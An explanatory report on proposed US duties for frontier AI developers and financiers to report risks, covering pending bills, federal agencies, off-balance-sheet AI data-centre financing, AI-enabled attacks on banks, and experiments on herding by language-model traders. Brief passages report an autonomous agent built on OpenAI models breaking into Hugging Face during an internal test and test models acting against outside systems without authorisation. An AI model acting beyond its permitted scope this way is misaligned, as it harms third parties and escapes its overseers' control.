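# Mandatory reporting of frontier AI risks to the US government for financial stability and national security

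## What is a duty to report AI risks to the government?

A duty to report AI risks legally requires companies that build or finance advanced artificial intelligence to give specified information to a government body. Some of this information covers what AI models can do, what has gone wrong with them, and whether outsiders have broken into the companies that hold them. The rest is financial, mainly who has lent to AI businesses and who has promised to pay if those businesses cannot.

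The case for such a duty starts from the fact that the people responsible for containing a danger may not know about it. If a company tests a new model and finds that it can break into banks, the banks and their supervisors will not know unless the company tells them. In a related case in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began during an internal test of hacking skill, with a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

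The financial gap concerns how much companies have committed to AI and who would bear any losses. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, took its first close look at how companies pay for AI data centres. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that seven large technology companies had more than $1 trillion in leases that have not yet begun and more than $2 trillion in long-term purchase contracts and guarantees. (Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) puts the leases slightly lower, at "approaching" $1 trillion.) These are off-balance-sheet commitments, promises to pay that do not count among a company's debts. The $3 trillion is a maximum, before any discounting, and the Federal Reserve warns against comparing it directly with debt, so it is not a forecast of losses. It is harder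 to find out who would bear any losses. "It is hard to know where risk resides," said Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, in a speech quoted in *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026). Barr was referring to investors, but the central bank has a similar problem. According to Lichtenberg, it says that private credit deals, which are loans from investment funds and other non-bank lenders, make the full total harder to measure.

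At the start of December 2026, no general federal duty to report these risks was in force. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation". Several bills in Congress would create such a duty, but they "have yet to become law", according to a summary of *United States*, a survey of the field by Tam, a lawyer. For now, developers are subject to a few state laws and voluntary commitments.

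### Four terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the unreleased OpenAI model in the Hugging Face breach. Each law or bill sets a different threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the oversight of such models, covers only developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, also a House bill, instead sets its threshold at $100 million in computing costs.

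The *developer* is the company that trains the model, which was OpenAI in the Hugging Face case. A bank that buys access to a model is a customer, and a company that only rents out the machines is a supplier. One firm can hold several of these roles. Amazon trains its own Nova models, offers models through its cloud service Bedrock, and is among the seven companies whose commitments the Federal Reserve added up. It could therefore have to file one kind of report as a developer and another as a guarantor or tenant of data centres.

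*Systemic financial risk* is the risk that losses or failures spread until the financial system can no longer serve the economy. AI raises this concern because many lenders have made related bets, whereas a single bankrupt data centre would leave its bank with an ordinary bad loan. Lichtenberg reports that the largest US bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre builders, private credit funds, utilities and similar borrowers. If AI revenues disappointed, several of those borrowers could fall behind on payments at around the same time, and the banks might cut lending to businesses unrelated to AI.

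A *national security risk* here is the risk that a model gives an adversary the means to do large-scale harm to the country's defences, essential services or population, or that the model does such harm without anyone directing it. For example, a foreign intelligence service might steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It could then run the model without the developer watching and use it to hack a power grid.

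Risks to financial stability and national security overlap. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that Barr's speech also covered attackers equipped with AI, and rogue AI agents, exploiting weaknesses in the financial system. Such an attack on a payment network would concern both bank supervisors and security agencies.

### Three kinds of report

Proposals for reporting differ mainly in the moment at which the information reaches the government, and in who holds it.

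| Kind of report | Who files | Who could receive it | What the recipient could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report, after something has gone wrong or nearly so | The developer | Homeland Security or Commerce | Warn other companies, investigate, look for the same fault elsewhere |
| Pre-release report, before others can use the model | The developer | Commerce's model-testing centre, with help from intelligence agencies | Test the model, and give banks or utilities time to repair weak points |
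| Exposure report, at regular intervals | Banks, insurers, investment funds and large technology companies | Financial regulators | Add up positions across firms, test how losses would spread, tighten supervision |

An incident report has the firmest factual basis because it describes something that has happened. For the same reason, the first report of a new danger comes only after harm or a near miss. The report can help prevent a second incident. If one developer's agent escapes from a test environment through a flaw in widely used software, other developers that run the software can fix the flaw, but only if the agency that received the report warns them.

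Pre-release reports rest on weaker evidence than incident reports, because tests miss things and users will try what the testers did not think of. The government may therefore want access to the model as well as a report about it. A developer may also discover months after release, without any incident, that its model can do something dangerous, and neither kind of report would cover this. A House bill introduced on 25 June 2026 would require developers to report the dangerous capabilities they discover in their models, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

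Exposure reports differ from both in that a single one may reveal nothing alarming. A life insurer that has bought $500 million of data-centre debt may have made a sensible investment. The danger appears when a regulator compares forty such reports and finds that the debts all depend on rent from the same two tenants. The Federal Reserve's November report, quoted in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026), concluded that the links among builders, lenders and financing vehicles "create vulnerabilities that necessitate close monitoring". Close monitoring requires data from both sides of a loan or guarantee. Lichtenberg notes that Federal Reserve staff have also begun to model AI scenarios, from a growth boom to a disappointment. Exposure reports would let them use actual holdings where they now have to estimate.

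### Publication, audit, licensing and the power to stop a model

Bills often combine reporting with other obligations. The FRONTIER Act would require model cards (short descriptions of a model and its limits), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with the burden varying by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

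Larkmoor, an invented developer, has trained a frontier model. In the latest round of tests, the model broke into a copy of a regional bank's network and reached the payment system. Larkmoor has also guaranteed $4 billion of debt owed by a special-purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that exists to own one data centre and borrow against it.

Under a reporting duty, Larkmoor would have to send the test result to a named agency by a fixed date, and the terms of the guarantee to a financial regulator. Both could stay confidential. The duty would only require reporting, so Larkmoor could still release the model and sign a second guarantee the next day, as long as it reported those too.

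A duty to publish would require Larkmoor to post its safety framework on its website, where customers, journalists and rivals could read which dangers the company tests for and how it responds to them. Larkmoor would leave out how the model entered the bank, because attackers could read that too. The need to keep such details from attackers is the main argument for adding a confidential channel. California has both channels. Tam notes that its law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks and report critical incidents. However, if Larkmoor reports confidentially and the agency does nothing, nobody outside will find out.

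In an independent audit, an outside firm would check whether Larkmoor ran the tests it promised in its framework and recorded the results honestly. The government might see the auditor's conclusion but none of the underlying material. Audits and reports partly make up for each other's weaknesses. A report is the company's own account, which an auditor can check. Audits under Illinois's law will take place once a year, starting in 2028, while an incident report can arrive within days.

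Under a licensing system, Larkmoor would have to wait for the agency's permission, whereas under a reporting duty it can carry on without a reply. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed a licensing system modelled on national bank charters. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes it as a framework that she has not yet introduced as a bill. Congress would decide whether a company valued at $1 billion or more could do business in AI, a new federal authority would charter smaller companies, and no high-risk system could be sold until the government had approved it. Accounts of the FRONTIER Act also mention licences, but these are for the outside organisations that assess developers. A Commerce official would issue them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations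 are lawmakers pushing?*, and Larkmoor would not need one.

If an agency had the power to stop a model, Larkmoor would still be free to release it, but the agency could intervene during development or after release. The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (as quoted by WLRN). Either power would be of little use without reports, because an official who hadn't heard about the test on the bank's network would have no grounds for an order. But an agency with no power over Larkmoor could still use its report to warn the bank.

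All five are legal obligations or powers, unlike the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls that six technology companies signed in September 2026. At a later meeting, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by the end of January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Reuters does not list reporting to a federal agency among the milestones. If Larkmoor had signed the accord and then missed every date, it would not have broken any law.

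### The federal bodies

The Commerce Department, which promotes American industry and controls exports of advanced chips, would run much of the oversight under the FRONTIER Act. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. In autumn 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (12 October 2026). An executive order of 29 September had directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter (2026) point out in *What's In A Name?* that the order places no obligation on private companies.

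The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Department of Homeland Security includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps operators of power, water, finance and other essential services defend themselves.

The Treasury Department manages the government's finances and leads federal work on the financial sector's cyber security. Its secretary chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which brings the main financial regulators together to look for threats to the system as a whole. The Office of Financial Research (OFR), inside the Treasury, collects and analyses data for FSOC. The Federal Reserve supervises large banks and, according to its *Financial Stability Report* (May 2026), seeks to "minimize and contain systemic risks". The Securities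 and Exchange Commission requires companies with publicly traded securities to disclose important facts to investors, so much of what it collects is public.

It is unclear whether the security bodies could use the information they received. CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, and has had no permanent director since the last one resigned, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It has also stopped publishing its research, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with its findings, while others expect the move to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) describes staff and budget cuts that have weakened the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's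 ability to detect and respond to threats.

A report might also not reach financial regulators, because Commerce, Homeland Security and the National Security Agency have no seats on FSOC. If Larkmoor reported its bank test to CAISI, the bank's regulators would learn of it only if someone at Commerce forwarded the report.

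## How could the financing of AI cause a financial crisis?

Companies borrow to build data centres years before they know how many customers will pay to use them. If AI revenue falls short, some borrowers will miss payments, and their lenders and guarantors will take losses. Economies usually absorb such losses. They would cause a crisis only if lenders and investors rushed to sell other assets to raise cash and then cut lending to businesses unrelated to AI.

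### From a data centre to a credit squeeze

A company building a computing centre often signs a lease with a large technology company first, then uses the promised rent to persuade lenders to pay for construction, a practice described in UA.News' *US Federal Reserve finds over $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI obligations*. Hyperscalers, the few companies that run computing centres at the largest scale, can similarly use their customers' contracts as security for loans. Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt* gives OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle as an example of such a contract. Repayment of all these loans ultimately depends on what people and businesses pay for AI.

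Bain & Company, a consulting firm, calculates that the computing power needed by 2030 will require about $2 trillion a year in new AI revenue, according to a commentary in Capital Ethiopia (2026). Borrowers could get into trouble even if revenue merely arrives after their debts fall due. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr made this point in the speech that Richter quotes, saying that AI could vastly improve productivity and still disappoint investors on timing. Customers could also switch to cheaper models, a possibility that the European Central Bank (ECB) raised in its November 2026 review, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

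Missed payments would probably cluster around the dates when loans come due. Companies often repay an old loan by taking out a new one, so a data centre with a paying tenant can still default if lenders are unwilling to make the new loan. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, has warned that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance loans that mature between 2027 and 2029, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*. After a recent fall in the market, some lenders became reluctant to take on more AI debt and some companies shelved planned bond offerings.

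A lender that seizes the data centre may not recover much. Chips account for most of the cost, and Barr warned that newer technology could quickly overtake them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also warned about depreciating hardware on 13 November. *OCC Flags Credit Risks For Banks In AI Infrastructure Boom* (Hill, 2026) reports that the OCC also listed opaque funding arrangements and opposition to data-centre projects among the credit risks for banks. Many of the losses would fall outside banks, however. UA.News reports that the riskier debt may end up with insurers, high-yield bond funds and private credit funds.

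Forced sales become likely when investors have borrowed to buy assets that are falling in price. Suppose a hedge fund owns $100 million of technology shares, bought with $20 million of its own money and $80 million of borrowed money. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund still owes $80 million, so its own stake halves to $10 million. To return to its original ratio of $5 of shares for every $1 of its own money, it has to sell $40 million of shares, and those sales push down the value of other funds' shares.

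This matters now because hedge funds have borrowed heavily. The Federal Reserve found their leverage at its highest level since it began collecting the data in 2013, Schroeder reports. A version of this mechanism occurred in Britain in 2026, after conflict broke out in the Middle East. Hedge funds cut their borrowing and amplified movements in UK government bond yields, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026). The market coped, partly because the short-term lending that supports bond trading kept working.

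Investment funds can face the same pressure even if they haven't borrowed. If investors ask for their money back faster than a fund can sell its loans, the fund has to sell what it can or refuse withdrawals. The Bank of England noted that some private credit funds open to ordinary savers had already limited withdrawals by July.

Credit then tightens for borrowers such as hospitals and haulage firms. The economy could also weaken without any bank getting into difficulty. AI investment has driven much of US growth in 2026, so a halt to construction would reduce output directly. Households whose shares had fallen would probably also spend less.

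### Who bears the loss in a special-purpose vehicle

When a large technology company puts a data centre into a special-purpose vehicle, it rents the site and may guarantee some of its value, but it does not owe the vehicle's debt. Protos explains that under US accounting rules, a lease enters the balance sheet only when the building becomes available for use. Until then, investors have to look for it in the footnotes.

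Meta's Hyperion project, a data-centre campus in Louisiana, is a large example. Meta and Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, announced the terms in October 2025:

- **Ownership.** Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of a joint venture, and Meta owns 20%. The partners expected to spend about $27 billion on buildings and on long-lasting power, cooling and network equipment.
- **Borrowing.** Blue Owl's side raised part of its money by selling bonds privately to Pimco, a large bond investor, and to others.
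- **Lease.** Meta rents the whole campus, at first for four years, with options to extend.
- **Guarantee.** If Meta leaves within the first 16 years of operation and the campus has lost too much value, Meta may have to pay the joint venture cash, up to a cap.

The short lease lets Meta leave if it needs less computing power than it expected. Bondholders would be unlikely to lend $27 billion against four years of rent alone, so Meta's guarantee gives them some protection after that. They would lose money if Meta left and the campus sold for so little that the guarantee's capped payment could not cover the gap. Meta also earns large profits from advertising, which doesn't depend on demand for rented AI computing power, but not every guarantor has a separate source of profit like this.

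Larkmoor is an invented AI developer, and all the figures in this example are also invented. It leases a $5 billion data centre from a separate company, called a vehicle, and has guaranteed the vehicle's $4 billion of debt. An investment fund put in $1 billion as owner, life insurers lent $3 billion, and a private credit fund lent $1 billion, agreeing that the insurers would be repaid first. The private credit fund had borrowed $600 million of that $1 billion from a bank. Larkmoor's products sell badly, and after four years it gives up the lease. No other tenant wants ageing chips at the old rent, so the vehicle sells everything for $2 billion, half of what it owes.

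| Who | Amount at stake | Loss if Larkmoor honours the guarantee | Loss if Larkmoor can find only $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkmoor | $4 billion guarantee | $2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Investment fund (owner) | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Private credit fund | $1 billion | None | $1 billion |
| Life insurers | $3 billion | None | $0.5 billion |
| **Total loss** | | **$3 billion** | **$3 billion** |

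The guarantee changes who bears the loss but does not reduce the total. It is least reliable when lenders need it, because the weak sales that made Larkmoor leave have also drained its cash.

If Larkmoor cannot pay, the private credit fund still owes the bank $600 million and has received nothing from the vehicle. To repay the bank, the fund sells loans that it made to a hospital operator and a haulage firm. Because it is selling in a hurry, it gets 90 cents on the dollar and has to sell about $667 million of loans. Other funds that hold similar loans may now have to value them at 90 cents on the dollar too, and their own banks may ask for more security. The hospital operator's next loan will cost more, even though it has never bought any AI.

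### Circular financing

Circular financing occurs when a supplier invests in its own customer. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in a young cloud company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, but nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything yet. An investor who takes those sales as evidence of demand is partly counting the chipmaker's own money. If the sales raise its share price, the chipmaker can more easily afford to invest again.

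Barr said that hyperscalers and chipmakers have invested a total of more than $100 billion in equity in AI labs and young cloud companies. Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’* quotes him as saying that these investments are a small share of the investors' balance sheets but "critical for the smaller firms receiving the investments". The smaller firms will eventually have to replace this money with revenue from customers.

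Large companies also support their customers through guarantees. Smaller firms that can no longer borrow cheaply on their own credit borrow against chips and data centres, and a stronger company promises the lenders a minimum resale value. The chipmaker Nvidia now backs small AI cloud companies in this way, which lets them raise private money on attractive terms, according to Capital Ethiopia. In a downturn, a chipmaker with such commitments could lose money on its shares and its sales at the same time, and then have to pay out on its guarantees because a glut of second-hand chips had pushed resale prices below the promised minimum.

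These arrangements can be sensible. A chipmaker may know better than anyone that customers are coming, and a young company does not have to repay money it raised by selling shares. The Federal Reserve also thinks circular financing could help contain a downturn, because the largest firms would absorb losses that might otherwise spread. But it cautioned, Schroeder reports, that those firms' exposure could be "substantially larger" than the liabilities on their balance sheets. Outsiders still cannot tell how many orders would remain if suppliers stopped investing in their customers.

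### What the central banks have counted

The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 reports that companies issued $680 billion of new debt for data centres and other advanced computing in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in the whole of 2023. Such borrowing now makes up about 31% of the debt issued by non-financial companies with good credit ratings, up from less than 6% in 2023. Habertürk's *Fed'in raporu yapay zekanın finansal istikrara yönelik riskler arasında öne çıktığını gösterdi* (2026) reports more than $1.1 trillion of outstanding debt, a figure that appears to cover only publicly traded debt and so leaves out private credit.

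The total of more than $3 trillion covers promises by Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Mint (2026) dates the underlying figures to the second quarter of 2026. Barr used the total for off-balance-sheet obligations alone, and the leases, contracts and guarantees add up to about $3 trillion without any debt. Schroeder, however, describes the total as including debt. Barr expected the seven companies' ordinary debt to pass $800 billion by the end of the year, on top of the $3 trillion.

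Adding the two would still exaggerate what the companies owe. Rent of $1 billion a year for 15 years counts as $15 billion of the $3 trillion, but at an interest rate of 6% it is worth only about $9.7 billion today. The company also gets the use of a data centre, and it may never have to pay anything on its guarantees. The growth of the total is more informative than its size. Moody's counted $662 billion of leases not yet begun at the five largest US hyperscalers at the end of 2025, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). Six months later the Federal Reserve found about $1 trillion, though it included two more companies.

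The largest US banks have nearly $1 trillion of exposure, but how much they might lose depends on who the borrowers are. If an AI company failed, the utilities in that total would probably keep paying because they have many other customers, but a data-centre builder might not. A regulator therefore can't tell much about the danger from the total without breaking it down by borrower.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed 23 market contacts, and 20 of them (87%) named AI as a risk. This is limited evidence of a coming crisis. With so few respondents, one changed answer would move the result by more than four percentage points, and respondents named concerns without estimating the probability of a crisis. Some were concerned about cyberattacks or a fall in share prices, and others about complex financing. Still, the share rose from 50% in the spring, which suggests that concern spread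 quickly among market professionals.

Officials had been slower to worry about the debt. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to the Treasury Secretary about AI financing in January 2026. A month later, Ma (2026) reported in *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt* that Federal Reserve economists were not yet very concerned about technology companies' borrowing. Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the ECB, said in November that the bank had mainly worried about overvalued shares a year earlier. Bentzien, in *Vujcic*, quotes him as saying that it now also worries about AI financing spreading into debt markets and about the concentration of exposures.

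The ECB estimates off-balance-sheet commitments at $4.5 trillion, 50% more than the Federal Reserve's estimate. The ECB's figure covers the same seven companies plus Anthropic, an AI developer, whose promises to buy computing power may explain part of the gap. These promises could overlap with other commitments in the total. If a cloud company signed a lease to serve Anthropic, for example, the total would include both the lease and Anthropic's promise to buy the computing power. Protos reports that the total was 287% higher than in 2025, which implies about $1.2 trillion a year earlier if the ECB counted in the same way.

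European banks have much less at stake directly. By June they had committed €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain, including €11 billion not yet drawn, according to UA.News' *ECB warns borrowing boom for AI infrastructure poses risks to euro area*. The ECB worries more about investment funds. Realtid's *ECB varnar* reports Vujčić's warning that a sudden fall in prices could lead to large withdrawals and forced sales.

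In its July report, the Bank of England called the pace of AI investment historically unprecedented, but found little evidence that AI companies' borrowing was preventing other businesses or governments from raising money. In November, however, Vujčić warned that competition for funding could raise governments' borrowing costs. The two views are compatible because the Bank described what had happened by July, while Vujčić was talking about what might follow. The Bank judged UK banks resilient, but was most concerned that several weaknesses, such as expensive shares and heavy hedge-fund borrowing, would cause trouble at the same time.

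### Would it be another telecoms bust?

There are good reasons to expect an AI downturn to hurt investors without bringing down the banks. Barr said he was "less concerned about direct losses" because the boom still relies on a limited amount of debt, and he described bank capital as a bulwark. The Bank of England noted that rising share prices have partly reflected good earnings. The largest builders also have income from other businesses to pay their debts. Demand may also turn out to be strong enough, a possibility Barr left open.

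The late-1990s telecoms boom, which the Federal Reserve has compared to the AI boom, is the most useful test of this argument. Telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for traffic that grew more slowly than they had forecast. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers money to buy their products, an earlier form of circular financing. Share prices collapsed from 2000, and WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, went bankrupt in 2002 after an accounting fraud came to light. Yet the recession lasted only from March to November 2001, according to the Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, and no general banking crisis followed.

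The Federal Reserve compared hyperscalers' investment and debt since 2020 with those of telecoms companies from 1995. The hyperscalers had not yet overtaken the telecoms companies, but Barr said that "they may do so soon". The hyperscalers are much stronger companies than most of the carriers that failed, which had little income from other businesses.

Unused fibre kept most of its technical value, and later internet companies could buy it cheaply, whereas an AI chip left idle for five years may be almost worthless. Barr's speech instead compared fibre with AI's substations and grid connections, which could also go unused for years in some areas. Lenders to a failed data centre could therefore recover part of the value of the site but very little of the value of the chips.

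The largest difference between the telecoms bust and the 2008 crisis may be who held the debt. In the telecoms bust, shareholders and bondholders took much of the loss, and many of them had not borrowed to invest. In 2008, losses on American mortgages fell on banks and other firms that had borrowed many times their own capital and had to sell assets or seek a rescue. The ECB mentions both the dotcom and subprime bubbles as parallels for today's shift into debt.

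For banks, the evidence so far suggests an outcome closer to 2001, because they have more capital and the largest borrowers are profitable. The evidence is much less clear for hedge funds and private credit, because hedge funds have borrowed heavily and the Federal Reserve cannot fully measure private loans to AI companies. Estimating how far losses would spread would require knowing which funds hold the debt and which banks have lent to those funds.

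## How could AI systems themselves disrupt banks and markets?

AI models could disrupt the financial system even if every loan to an AI company were sound. Attackers could use a model to break into many banks at once. Funds that rely on similar models could all sell at the same moment, and a faulty update from one supplier could delay payments at dozens of banks.

Regulators are most worried about cyberattacks. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that the G20 governments set up after the 2008 financial crisis. In August 2026 he warned about frontier AI in his *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). He called AI's effect on cyber risk the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*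 (Martin, 2026).

### A flaw that many banks share

Banks buy much of their software from the same companies, so a flaw in one product can expose many banks to attack. Finding a serious flaw has usually taken skilled people a lot of time, but a model that does it quickly and cheaply lets an attacker search many more products. Bailey said AI could change the speed, scale and economics of an attack, according to The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*.

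Suppose 40 banks use the same program to send payments to one another. An attacker's AI model finds a way into the program on Monday, and by Tuesday the attacker has frozen it at 12 of the banks, whose customers can't pay wages or suppliers. The other 28 banks were counting on $6 billion from those 12 that day to make their own payments, so they have to borrow. But lenders don't know which banks the attacker has already entered, and some stop lending to all 40. The technical failure has then become a financial one, because sound banks can no longer raise cash.

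The same model can also prevent the attack if the company that makes the payment program uses it to find the flaw first and sends a repair to all 40 banks. Much therefore depends on who gets the model first and how fast the banks install repairs. But a bank that installs a repair without testing it may break its own payment system, a risk Bailey also warned about. Martin notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned of the opposite danger, that organisations will fail to keep up with the faster pace of repairs.

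Part of this chain has already happened. In the Hugging Face breach, an AI agent broke into a real company without anyone telling it to. Martin reports that models in security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute have acted against outside systems without authorisation. An AI attack that stops payments across several banks is still hypothetical, though Bailey has asked banks and technology companies to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms".

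### The Mythos warning of April 2026

In early April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic gave it to only about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to repair important systems before similar tools became widely available. Outlook Business' *US Authorities Urge Wall Street Banks to Test Anthropic Mythos AI* reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, the model found browser flaws that could let one website read data from another, such as a bank's.

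The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to an emergency meeting. The failure of any of these banks could endanger the whole financial system, according to Semafor's *Fed, Treasury summon Wall Street chiefs over AI fears* (2026). Bessent and Powell urged the banks to use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems, but mentioned no specific threat. Anthropic had publicly named only one bank with access, JPMorgan Chase. Outlook Business reports that Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were also said to be testing the model.

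Although the Federal Reserve had been warned about the model, it went without access for at least three months after the meeting, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. At his confirmation hearing on 21 April, Kevin Warsh, who later succeeded Powell, was asked about Mythos and said that a central bank "needs to be on the front end" of AI, according to FedScoop's *Fed needs to be proactive on cyber risks from AI models* (2026). In June, Anthropic gave access to more than 150 further organisations in 15 countries. On 15 July, Warsh told the Senate that he was still asking for access to Mythos and other new models for the Federal Reserve and other institutions. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said. CNBC could not establish whether the Federal Reserve had gained access since then.

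Voluntary disclosure partly worked here. Anthropic discussed the model with US officials before releasing it, and the largest banks heard about the danger within days. But Anthropic decided whom to tell and when. A developer that feared bad publicity or wanted to launch before a rival could have said nothing, and Bessent and Powell would have had no reason to call the meeting. The smaller banks that run the same software weren't at the meeting, so they depended on their suppliers or someone in government to pass on the warning.

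A reporting duty would not by itself have solved the Federal Reserve's problem. It would have forced a developer to disclose what it had kept quiet, but the Fed already knew about Mythos and needed to use the model, or to see what it had found in the software the Fed runs. Anthropic may not have been the only obstacle. Warsh said he had been sharing his views with "authorities across the government", which suggests that other officials had some say over access. In June, a federal export-control directive led Anthropic to disable a newer version, Mythos 5, and the Commerce Department then allowed selected "trusted partners" to use it again. If Congress wants financial regulators to be able to test such models, it would have to say so in the law.

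### When similar models sell together

Markets stay orderly partly because investors disagree. When one fund wants to sell, another may think the price is a bargain. If many funds take advice from the same model, they could all interpret news the same way.

Suppose ten funds each own $1 billion of shares in the same technology companies, and every $1 billion of net sales lowers the share price by 3% of its starting level. A chipmaker then reports weak orders, and each fund's model recommends selling $200 million of shares, buying $200 million or doing nothing. If the price falls by 5% or more, every fund sells another $200 million to limit its losses.

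| | Ten different models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Funds that sell | 5 | 10 |
| Funds that buy | 3 | 0 |
| Net sales | $400 million | $2 billion |
| First fall in price | 1.2% | 6% |
| Further sales after the first fall | None | $2 billion |
| **Total fall in price** | **1.2%** | **12%** |

When the funds share a model, the same news causes a price fall ten times as large. Nobody buys, and the first fall is big enough to set off a second. Forced sales by indebted hedge funds could then push the price down further.

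In August 2007, several hedge funds using similar mathematical trading rules lost heavily within a few days, apparently because one of them sold in a hurry and pushed down the prices of shares the others also held. It is less clear whether language models would make such episodes more common.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee tested whether language models herd, meaning that they ignore what they know and copy other investors. The economists repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, with language models in place of the people. In the game, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Its price starts at 50, rises after each purchase and falls after each sale. Eight traders act in turn. Each can see what earlier traders did and has a private hint about the value that is right 70% of the time. If the first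 trader's hint points to 100, that trader should value the asset at 70 (a 70% chance of 100) and buy it for 50.

The four models, from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, followed their own hints more often than the professionals did. In the first version of the game, the models followed them in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In a second version, where the price moved more slowly, the figures were 97% and 51%. When the models ignored their hints, they traded against the crowd.

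This result offers only limited reassurance, because a fund would probably tune its model for profit. Copying other traders can be profitable because their trades reveal some of what they know, but the models often overlooked this. After Hansen and Lee told them when copying would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the second version of the game, and their average winnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A fund that wants higher returns may therefore end up with a model that herds more.

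The models also made mistakes when information came in an unfamiliar form. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, the models traded the wrong way in about a quarter of decisions. The most advanced of the four, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, handled the reversed colors, so newer models may be less prone to this error.

Hansen and Lee acknowledge that the game also leaves out the danger in the table. Each trader had its own hint, whereas real funds mostly read the same news. If all eight traders had received the same bad hint and followed it, all eight would have sold, and the experiment would have counted every sale as rational. A discussant in the Dallas Fed's *AI and Financial Stability* also suggested that the models may have avoided herding simply because someone had instructed them to.

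*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, came closer to testing the danger in the table by giving AI investors the same information. Thirty of them hold money in a fund, and each chooses between taking out $1 now and staying for a later payout. Another 20 investors never leave. The fund has to sell $1.25 of assets for every $1 it pays out early, so each withdrawal leaves less for those who stay. When the fund's prospects are fairly good, an investor who stays might get $1.40 if the other 29 also stay, but only about $0.92 if they all leave. Each investor's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the others to do.

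Thirty copies of a DeepSeek language model, given identical instructions, made different decisions in cases like this. Some predicted that the others would leave and some predicted that they would stay, so only part of the group withdrew. This is evidence against the assumption in the table that one shared model produces one decision. But the copies did all act alike when the fund's prospects were clear, withdrawing if they were bad and staying if they were good. A regulator would find it hard to predict what happens in the uncertain cases in between.

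Simpler programs that learn by trial and error, a method already common in automated trading, did more harm. When there was a chance that the fund would default and pay nothing, these programs withdrew too often, even when the fund was strong and staying would have earned them more. Anand and colleagues explain that the programs gave too much weight to rare losses as they learned. Regulators would therefore need to know what kind of software funds use as well as how many funds share it. Trading firms hold most of that information, so a reporting duty that covered only AI developers would miss it.

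### Trading programs that learn to collude

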